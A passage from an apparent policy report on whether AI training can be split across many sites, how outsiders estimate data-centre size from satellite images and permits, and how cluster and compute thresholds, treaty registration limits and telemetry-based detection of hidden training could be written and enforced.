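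The faster trend started from almost nothing, so Epoch AI also looked for limits to its growth. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a sixth of the example run. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different kind of work, so even this estimate may be too high. Bitcoin's computing hardware and buildings are worth around $30 billion. That much money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

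Epoch AI puts the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 1/300 the speed of a frontier data centre. That figure is probably about ten times too high. The batch size and timing that Lidin and colleagues report imply roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI's own range of 30 to 3,000 fits the lower number. A frontier data centre would then be about 4,000 times as fast.

Recent progress also looks slower than the trend. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience, whereas growth of 20-fold a year implies a run of more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. The obstacle is mostly economic. A company with billions of dollars gets more out of its chips in proper data centres, and decentralised projects have to attract chip owners who could rent their chips out elsewhere. A state or company that wanted to avoid attention would have different reasons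 for splitting a run, so a forecast based on volunteer networks does not cover it.

### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Everything so far concerns pre-training, which needs the most communication. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating the attempts the model learns from, and a group of chips with a copy of the weights can generate them without communicating with other groups.

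The generating chips send little data back to the trainers. If each token takes 8 bytes for its identity and probability, a batch of 67 million tokens comes to 0.5 GB, while the example model's gradients take 2 TB. The trainers have to send 2 TB of new weights in return, but in asynchronous reinforcement learning the generating chips don't have to wait for them. They continue with a version that is typically two to five updates old.

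Generation also needs much less memory than training. An 8-bit copy of the example model's weights takes 1 TB, which barely fits in the memory of sixteen H100s. Those GPUs could generate attempts with it, but they could not train the model.

Epoch AI describes the largest decentralised example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters, using four times as much computing as the machines that trained it. At that ratio, only 20,000 of the example run's 100,000 chips would have to exchange gradients. The other 80,000 could be almost anywhere, in groups of a few dozen.

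There is less evidence that this produces a good model. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the training method may have caused this rather than the distance. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster. Large companies may also prefer to keep generation on the same campus for convenience. Still, the share of chips that needs to be in one place falls as reinforcement learning takes up more of training.

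### How far each reason still binds a run to one site

The need for fast links is still the strongest of the four engineering reasons for large clusters. The costs below are for the example run. The last column assumes sites with 16 H100s each and ordinary internet connections.

| Reason | What still has to be close together | Cost of using ten large sites | Cost of using thousands of small sites |
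|---|---|---|---|
| Fast links | One replica, about 1,024 chips | 3 to 4 percent more time with dedicated fibre; perhaps 60 percent more computation without it | Perhaps six times the computation, with little evidence at this scale |
| Pooled memory | Enough chips for 16 TB: one Vera Rubin rack or at least 200 H100s | None | Severe: each copy of the model needs 13 sites or more and heavily compressed activations |
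| Recovery from failures | One replica and the copies of its state | None, and loosely joined groups lose less time than a single group that always restarts together | Lockstep is impractical, so groups must be able to continue without one another |
| Repairs and spares | Nothing, though each site needs spares and staff | 0.6 percent more servers, and extra wages of about 0.4 percent of the construction cost a year | About 48 repair trips a day, with 2 percent of sites down at any time |

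## Finding and measuring large sites from outside

A developer could divide the example run among ten large sites with little loss, so a regulator who relies on finding sites needs to know how small a site can be and still be detected. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which uses published documents and commercial satellite images to locate AI data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. A government could do better in its own country, where it can demand records from power companies and send inspectors.

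### From a news story to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers learn of a site from company announcements, the press, social media or older databases. A *New York Times* story, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi.
2. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land. In Mississippi they recognised Amazon's buildings because they had already studied similar ones in Indiana.
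3. They buy sharper images and look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.
4. They search for permits. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacity.
5. They count the cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove, and convert the heat into electrical power and the power into chips.

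The last step works because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans predict its capacity well. The power available to the computing equipment (IT power) is then

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

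where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the peak power of the whole site, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building states that the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is equivalent to 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

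The number of chips follows from

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{rated power per chip} \times 1.74}$$

where the factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a site has, so it usually assumes the types that the owner was buying about three months earlier. Finally it converts the total into H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speeds at 8-bit precision.

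### A worked example: Stargate Abilene

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings with chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI found six sources for the total power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. About 103 megawatts of that is IT power. For Nvidia chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts, the formula gives

$$\frac{103{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.2\ \text{kW} \times 1.74} \approx 49{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

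Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes 50,000 chips per building. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so a building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents and the whole site has about 1.02 million, ten times as many as the example run uses.

In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 megawatts each. The developer, Crusoe, had published the same figure earlier, so Oracle's statement is weaker confirmation than a new figure would be. But it implies 824 megawatts for all eight buildings, and Epoch AI's own total for the site was then 843, only 2 percent higher.

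Satellite images are less useful for telling when the chips start work. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. A month later Oracle said that 200 megawatts were running, which meant that only two buildings were in use. Epoch AI therefore estimates that the next two started in late May. A delay of weeks matters little to a regulator, since 16 months passed between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first building.

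### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The cooling model alone could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because the heat a cooling unit removes depends on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate.

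Using several kinds of evidence reduces the risk of a large error. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* found in August 2026 that the cooling at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing implied about 946.

A mistake about the equipment can ruin an estimate that relies on only one kind of evidence. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

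A mistake about the chips can be worse, because they are indoors and sites with similar power can have very different computing capacities. The table combines the Abilene figures with those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | IT power | Main chips, as Epoch AI estimates | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 81,000 |
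| Two buildings at Abilene | 206 MW | Nvidia GB200 | 255,000 |

In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It had revised the mix of chips it assumed was there, but its estimate of the site's power barely changed. Outside observation is therefore better suited to a threshold in megawatts than to one in computing capacity.

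### What the search has found

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that this was roughly 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 30 November 2026 the database covered 99 sites in several countries, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that these sites had 46 percent of the world's capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

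These were the five largest sites on 30 November, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

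Colossus 2 now leads in both power and computing capacity. On 6 November, New Carlisle still led in power, because Epoch AI then put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. New Carlisle is third in computing capacity because its chips do less work per watt. The figures for a single site can change a lot between versions of the database. Epoch AI has also put Prometheus at 536,000 H100-equivalents, and the construction cost used earlier for the example run is based on that figure.

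The seven-month doubling time of the record is uncertain. It corresponds to growth of 3.3 times a year, but when Epoch AI randomly varied its data within the likely margin of error, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest planned site by power is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

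The chips outside the database matter more to a regulator than the ranking of the largest sites. They would come to about 11 million H100-equivalents even if the world total had not grown since March 2026. Most of them are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and most small ones, and has searched the United States more thoroughly than other countries. But nobody outside the companies can say where all of these chips are.

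### Chinese sites

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn without the owner's help. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so Epoch AI concluded that its buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Modern AI servers need more than ten times as much power for their size as average servers, and so need more cooling. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts.

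Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghost images around the fans showed that some of this equipment was running. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use by August 2026, and a local government notice suggested that the fourth would follow around the end of the year. Epoch AI also assumes that 76 percent of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding district. That reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217, of which 170 are in use so far.

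Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's sales that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They estimate the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. So even this detailed study doesn't establish whether Horinger is larger or smaller than the example run's cluster. If a treaty limited sites to 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to go inside to determine whether Horinger exceeded the limit.

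At least one Chinese site is probably larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents at a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and expects 700 megawatts by late 2027. It lists ByteDance as the owner of the chips but marks this as speculative. Ulanqab had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Investigators can use such clustering to decide where to look, but not to identify who uses each building.

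Sites' announced capacity is often far above what is running. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that Envision's Galaxy Campus opened in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for the site in November was 118 megawatts, 6 percent of the plan. In another large project, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the matter cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

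*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had finished a 1-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. The story came from Bloomberg. A summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), attributes it to an unnamed person and gives no location. The same person said that Z.ai had built or was running several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each.

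These numbers are hard to reconcile if the site is full. At Horinger each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, so a full gigawatt site would hold roughly 500,000 to 650,000 such chips, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. That is more than half of the 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Five clusters of 20,000 chips would need only about 150 megawatts. The gigawatt is therefore probably the power the site can eventually supply, though Z.ai may also use other makers' chips.

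Cottier and Bye's search offers some support for this reading. They looked broadly across China's main data centre hubs and concluded that, of the leading candidates they examined closely, only the VNET and Wuhu sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Either Z.ai's site has far fewer chips than its power suggests, or their search of satellite images missed one of the largest AI data centres in the world.

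### The size at which sites disappear from view

An H100 chip alone draws 700 watts, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates is about as much as an average American home. With its share of the rest of the server and the cooling, each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts. The table applies this 1.5-kilowatt figure to sites of different sizes. The last column is based on Colossus 2, where 121 chillers could support 200 megawatts of IT power, and assumes that total power is 1.4 times IT power.

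| H100s on the site | Total power | Chillers like those at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (six servers) | 72 kW | 3 percent of one |
| 1,024 (one replica of the example model) | 1.5 MW | 1 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 MW | 4 |
| 10,000 (a tenth of the example run) | 15 MW | 7 |
| 100,000 (the example run) | 150 MW | 65 |

The largest site in the table needs 2,000 times as much power as the smallest. A site with 100,000 chips needs a substation, high-voltage lines and dozens of chillers, and it gives off enough heat to show up in infrared images. Burying the power lines would remove one of these signs, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is unlikely that any large data centre does this now. By contrast, six servers fit into an office building's computer room and could share its air conditioning.

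Sites between these extremes are hard to find because many other buildings resemble them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses also draw steady power on this smaller scale. Investigators could still use electricity records to find a building that looks ordinary but uses far too much power. But they would have to get the records from the power company, which is unlikely if the country's government is hiding the site.

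Epoch AI's database has a much higher threshold, generally including American sites only if they will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. Epoch AI warns that smaller sites are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing. A tenth of the example run would use 15 megawatts, far below that threshold.

More efficient chips are also bringing the example run's power demand closer to the floor. On Vera Rubin hardware, a cluster with the same computing capacity would need about 62 megawatts instead of 150. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that continued, the computing capacity that needs 150 megawatts today would need 15 in about five years. To keep finding clusters of a fixed computing capacity, a regulator would have to search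 for smaller and smaller sites.

### Whether to track sites or chips

Researchers disagree about how much finding large sites will matter once developers split training runs between sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about split runs are overstated, because each part of a frontier run would still be too large to keep secret, and connecting many smaller sites would take fibre-optic construction projects that are easy to spot. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for such a run, and cloud companies can see which customers rent large amounts of computing.

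Scher and Thiergart consider a different case, in which a government secretly breaks a treaty. It could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. They estimate that each site would use about 6 megawatts, slightly less than in the table, and consider that too little to expose the site. The government also would not have to build anything conspicuous, since the world already had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that AI chips may need distinctive cooling but expect that a state could disguise it.

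For the example run, the figures support Scher and Thiergart. Twenty sites are 4 percent of those 500 data centres, and each would need about four large chillers, which would hardly stand out on the roof of an existing data centre. The fibre would not be a reliable sign either, because the operator could lease a pair of fibres in an existing cable or use low-communication training over an ordinary commercial connection.

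Heim and Pilz are right about much larger runs. *Transformer* discusses training runs that may need 5 gigawatts by 2030. Such a run, split among 20 sites, would still need 250 megawatts at each, more than Horinger uses now. Keeping every site below 10 megawatts would take more than 500 sites, as many as the existing data centres Scher and Thiergart count above that size. Exchanging gradients at every step could also require laying new cables with over a hundred pairs of fibres, as in Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt network. Finding sites is therefore a good way to monitor the largest projects of the day, but it would not reliably enforce a fixed limit near the size of the example run.

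Reinforcement learning further weakens the case for focusing on large sites, as *Transformer* itself acknowledges, because the chips that generate a model's attempts at tasks don't need large sites or much fibre.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, so monitors could follow each chip from production onwards. Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would be wasteful, because more than 80 percent of the industry's power went to other work when they wrote, and some of the buildings house classified government networks. They also recommend watching data centre construction, and think watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where operators are less able to hide.

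The two positions are closer than they look, because Heim and Pilz's point about a dozen owners is an argument for tracking purchases. They say a government could follow the large companies' orders even if the chips went to many places. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip are also useful even against small clusters, while satellite images help most when inspectors can visit a suspicious site.

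Estimates of total chip sales cannot replace tracking individual chips. The example run's 100,000 H100s are 0.5 percent of the world total in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that known sites hold 30 to 79 percent of that total, so a cluster of that size could be missing from the known sites without noticeably changing the estimate. A registry could be far more precise for new chips, but millions are already in use. Scher and Thiergart would rely on owners' declarations and physical inspections to find those, so inspectors would still have to start at the data centres.

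## Writing a rule that uses large clusters

Whether a regulator tracks sites or chips, the law has to define the hardware it covers. The United States had such a definition for almost 15 months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the U.S. Code. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still considers it an important precedent because it showed that a government could run a reporting scheme, though nobody tested it against owners who had reason to conceal their clusters.

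### What counts as a cluster

The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered clusters of machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of such links joins them.

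Some sources give the network speed as 300 Gbit/s, which comes from a permanent rule that the Commerce Department proposed later, in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal raised the figure from 100 Gbit/s and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. The department had not finalised the rule by mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the order behind it was revoked two months later.

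Whether the threshold is 100 or 300 Gbit/s makes little difference. An H100's scale-out link runs at 400 Gbit/s, so an ordinary training cluster passes either test, while low-communication training can use links slower than both. Dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre was the bigger change. Suppose the example run used ten sites with 10,000 chips each and dedicated fibre between them. Under the order, each site would have been a separate cluster with a tenth of the speed that triggers reporting. Under the proposed rule, all ten would probably have formed one cluster, if the fibre counted as "data center networking".

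The speed condition is ambiguous because the order did not specify how many bits the numbers in each operation have. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, so the limit is about 101,000 chips and the example cluster would fall just below it. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast, and 51,000 chips are enough to reach the limit. Chip makers also advertise doubled speeds for calculations that skip zeros. The 2024 proposal excluded those speeds but still did not specify the number of bits. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* solves the problem by allowing a measure that multiplies the speed by the number of bits, which gives almost the same result for an H100 in both formats.

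Each condition reflects one of the engineering reasons for using large clusters and misses some of the training runs to which that reason no longer applies.

| Condition | Engineering reason behind it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Short, fast links and shared repair staff | Multi-site training, and perhaps runs that fill several buildings on one campus |
| Links above 100 or 300 Gbit/s | Replicas exchange gradients at every step | Low-communication training |
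| 10^20 operations per second | A frontier run has to finish within months | Several smaller clusters, or one smaller cluster that runs for longer |
| Chip memory (only in the draft treaty) | The chips must hold a full copy of the model | Smaller models, and copies that the operator splits between sites |

How the law combines the conditions matters as much as the numbers. The order required all three, so a cluster that failed any one was exempt. Under the draft treaty, chips belong to one cluster if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or they are networked to work on something together. The last condition covers training runs split between sites, whatever the distance or link speed. But an inspector can't apply it by looking at the hardware, and has to find out what the chips are doing.

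### Counting the training run instead

A rule with a training-compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act or the 10^26 in California's SB 53, doesn't have to define a cluster. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, such thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the total before training and others can verify it afterwards. The article recommends using them only to select models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is a poor measure of how harmful a particular model is.

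Laws differ in which computation they include in a model's training total. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, so it presumably covers reinforcement learning too.

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the total computation it needs. The example run takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP whether it uses one site or ten that exchange gradients at every step. Low-communication training wastes some computation, so with it the run might take 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP on ten sites and 7 × 10^26 on thousands of small ones. A developer who splits a run is therefore, if anything, more likely to cross the threshold, but others are less likely to notice.

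That is a serious weakness because, as Ansari points out, the EU, American and British systems have all relied on developers' own figures. Penalties may not make up for it. Rahman puts the fines under SB 53 at up to $1 million, while the example run's 84 million chip-hours would cost $168 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

### Whether decentralised training defeats thresholds

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that splitting training runs across facilities could make compute thresholds useless. He gives the example of a know-your-customer rule, which requires data centres to check who is renting large amounts of computing. Such a rule applies only above a certain amount, to spare small customers. Ball objects that anyone who knows the limit can avoid the check by keeping the work at each facility below it.

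This argument applies to only part of the executive order. For foreign customers of American cloud companies, the order covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data centre, so a run split between two sites would have fallen outside the definition, whatever its total. For American developers, the order set the limit at 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data) and didn't mention location, so splitting a run would not have changed a developer's duty to report it.

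Ball is therefore right about limits that apply to each facility, but a legislator can avoid the problem by writing a limit that applies to a customer's total use across facilities. Within one cloud company this total is simple to calculate, since the company already counts chip-hours to bill customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer can still divide the work among several companies, so the companies or a regulator would have to combine the totals.

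Ball's other objections are stronger and also apply to runs at a single site. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Better algorithms also let smaller models do what only large ones could before. Ball's example is GPT-4, which he describes as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Within 18 months, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, while the draft treaty assumes a tripling every year. At those rates, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would now take between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24.

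Because of these two trends, a legislator who wants to cover only the largest developers has to keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to cover every model above a given level of capability has to keep lowering it. The AI Act allows changes to its threshold but has no formula for them.

### How low to set the limit

A cluster threshold should follow from the training runs that the regulator wants to catch. If a cluster has a peak speed P and runs at a share u of that speed for a time T, it performs uPT operations. To catch every run of C operations that finishes within T, the threshold can be at most

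$$P = \frac{C}{u\,T}$$

At 40 percent of peak speed, the formula gives these thresholds, in H100-equivalents:

| Size of the run | Finished within a month | Finished within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 95,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,500 | 800 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 950 | 80 |

The executive order's limit of about 100,000 H100s would thus have covered a run of 10^26 FLOP only if the developer wanted to finish it in about a month. A company racing its competitors usually does, but a government secretly breaking a treaty may be willing to take longer.

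The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets much lower thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the example run, and require approval for those above 10^22. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered owner could easily train a model without the required approval but would find it hard to exceed the ban's limit.

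Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals, but it would affect many organisations. A company with two eight-GPU H100 servers in a building would be exempt until it added a third there. A single GB200 rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s, eleven times the limit. Ball notes that most universities have at most a few hundred GPUs, which is still far too many to avoid registration.

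Owners would have to register the location, type, number and connections of their chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the entry at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move any chips and would have to request it 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Some small owners would have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The treaty's drafters do not consider this onerous because cloud customers already work this way.

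By comparison, the Commerce Department expected its 2024 rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Nobody seems to have counted the clusters above the treaty's limit. If a tenth of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of about 100, there would be about 20,000 clusters of that size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same would take about 200 inspectors for the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, but 40,000 for 20,000 clusters. That is probably why the treaty would let its technical body order countries to bring their chips together in fewer places.

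Small clusters are also harder to find, and the treaty's drafters are already unsure about finding those with 1,000 chips. They discuss registering sites in stages instead, first those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit inspectors who are still building capacity, but it would give owners more time to hide chips.

If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, this limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, and it would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well, including research on decentralised training methods that would make it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Restricting that research would also hurt companies, which use methods like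 DiLoCo to cope with hardware failures and to combine power from several regions.

### Adding a limit on memory

The treaty, drafted by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally measured only a cluster's speed and connections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced that a cluster would also have to be registered if its chips had more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s have, because local memory limits the size of the model that a small site can train.

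Two limits are better than one because speed and memory do not rise together. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s would be within the speed limit, but their 2,256 GB of memory would be far over the memory limit, which allows only nine. Legitimate owners of H200s would therefore have to register once they had ten.

MIRI estimates that, with the change, secretly training a frontier model on unregistered hardware costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to runs much larger than anyone has tried. The treaty already banned such training, but a ban is hard to enforce if each site looks harmless on its own. Rahman finds that developers could avoid registration through distributed training, though it would cost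 them more than training on one cluster.

### What inspectors can do at a registered site

The treaty would allow on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Owners would have to declare what their chips were working on, and inspectors could rerun part of that work to check whether the results matched. This check, like the search for silent errors, is most reliable on hardware that gives exactly the same result every time.

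Much of this is routine in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The legal right to enter AI data centres and the staff to do it are missing. Methods that rely on the chips themselves are further from ready. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative, and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. The table combines some of these ratings with the treaty's other measures.

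| Measure | Can a regulator use it now? | Does it depend on large sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Yes, for rented chips | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Soon | No |
| Metering a site's power | Yes, for rough detection | Yes |
| Software that recognises training | Yes, if the operator cooperates | No, but someone has to know where the chips are |
| Inspectors and cameras | The methods exist, but no inspectorate does | Yes, in practice |
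| Circuits that count a chip's operations | No, they need research | No |
| Switching chips off remotely | No, this needs secure hardware | No |
| Cutting a site's power | Yes | Yes |

Power metering works best for the largest runs. Training the language model BLOOM used about 150 kilowatts on average, and the example run would use a thousand times as much. But a power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation of the same size, and Ansari found no published study of how often metering would raise false alarms.

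Circuits on the chip could count operations directly. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which would let the chip work only while its licence lasted. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up at most 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. In another design, all of the chip's data passes through a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure. The cheapest option adapts counters that H100s already have, but these were designed for finding software bugs, so an owner could easily falsify the readings. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. If work began now, such chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

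The treaty proposal is more optimistic, and estimates that engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years of the technology being ready, if governments had already located the chips. Ansari would not wait for tamper-proof hardware, and thinks it is enough for tampering to leave visible traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

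Software can already recognise training quite well. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that learned from 1,404 recorded runs on nine types of GPU to tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide anyway, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. The readings don't reveal the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. Training is hard to disguise because the backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and so uses more energy.

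The researchers then tried to evade their own classifier. Over five rounds they devised 20 kinds of disguise, and tested each one on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Average accuracy was still 92 percent, but it fell below 90 percent for five of the 20, and on the hardest workloads it was between 43 and 87 percent. Training on several GPUs at once was easier to recognise, and accuracy there was at least 99.6 percent. That is encouraging for large runs, though the largest test used only eight GPUs.

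Even a good classifier produces many false alarms if secret training is rare. This one missed 1.1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work. Suppose ten of 1,000 monitored clusters are secretly training a model. The classifier would flag nearly all of the ten, but also about 30 of the other 990, so about three of every four alarms would be false. Repeating the test may not help much, because the same legitimate program could set it off every time. An alarm is therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but it doesn't prove a violation.

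The method also works only if nobody has altered the readings. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company has little chance to alter them, but an owner who controls the whole machine could. Preventing that would take secure hardware that still needs development. For now, this kind of monitoring suits cloud companies better than treaty inspectors.

### Slowing the links and shutting down

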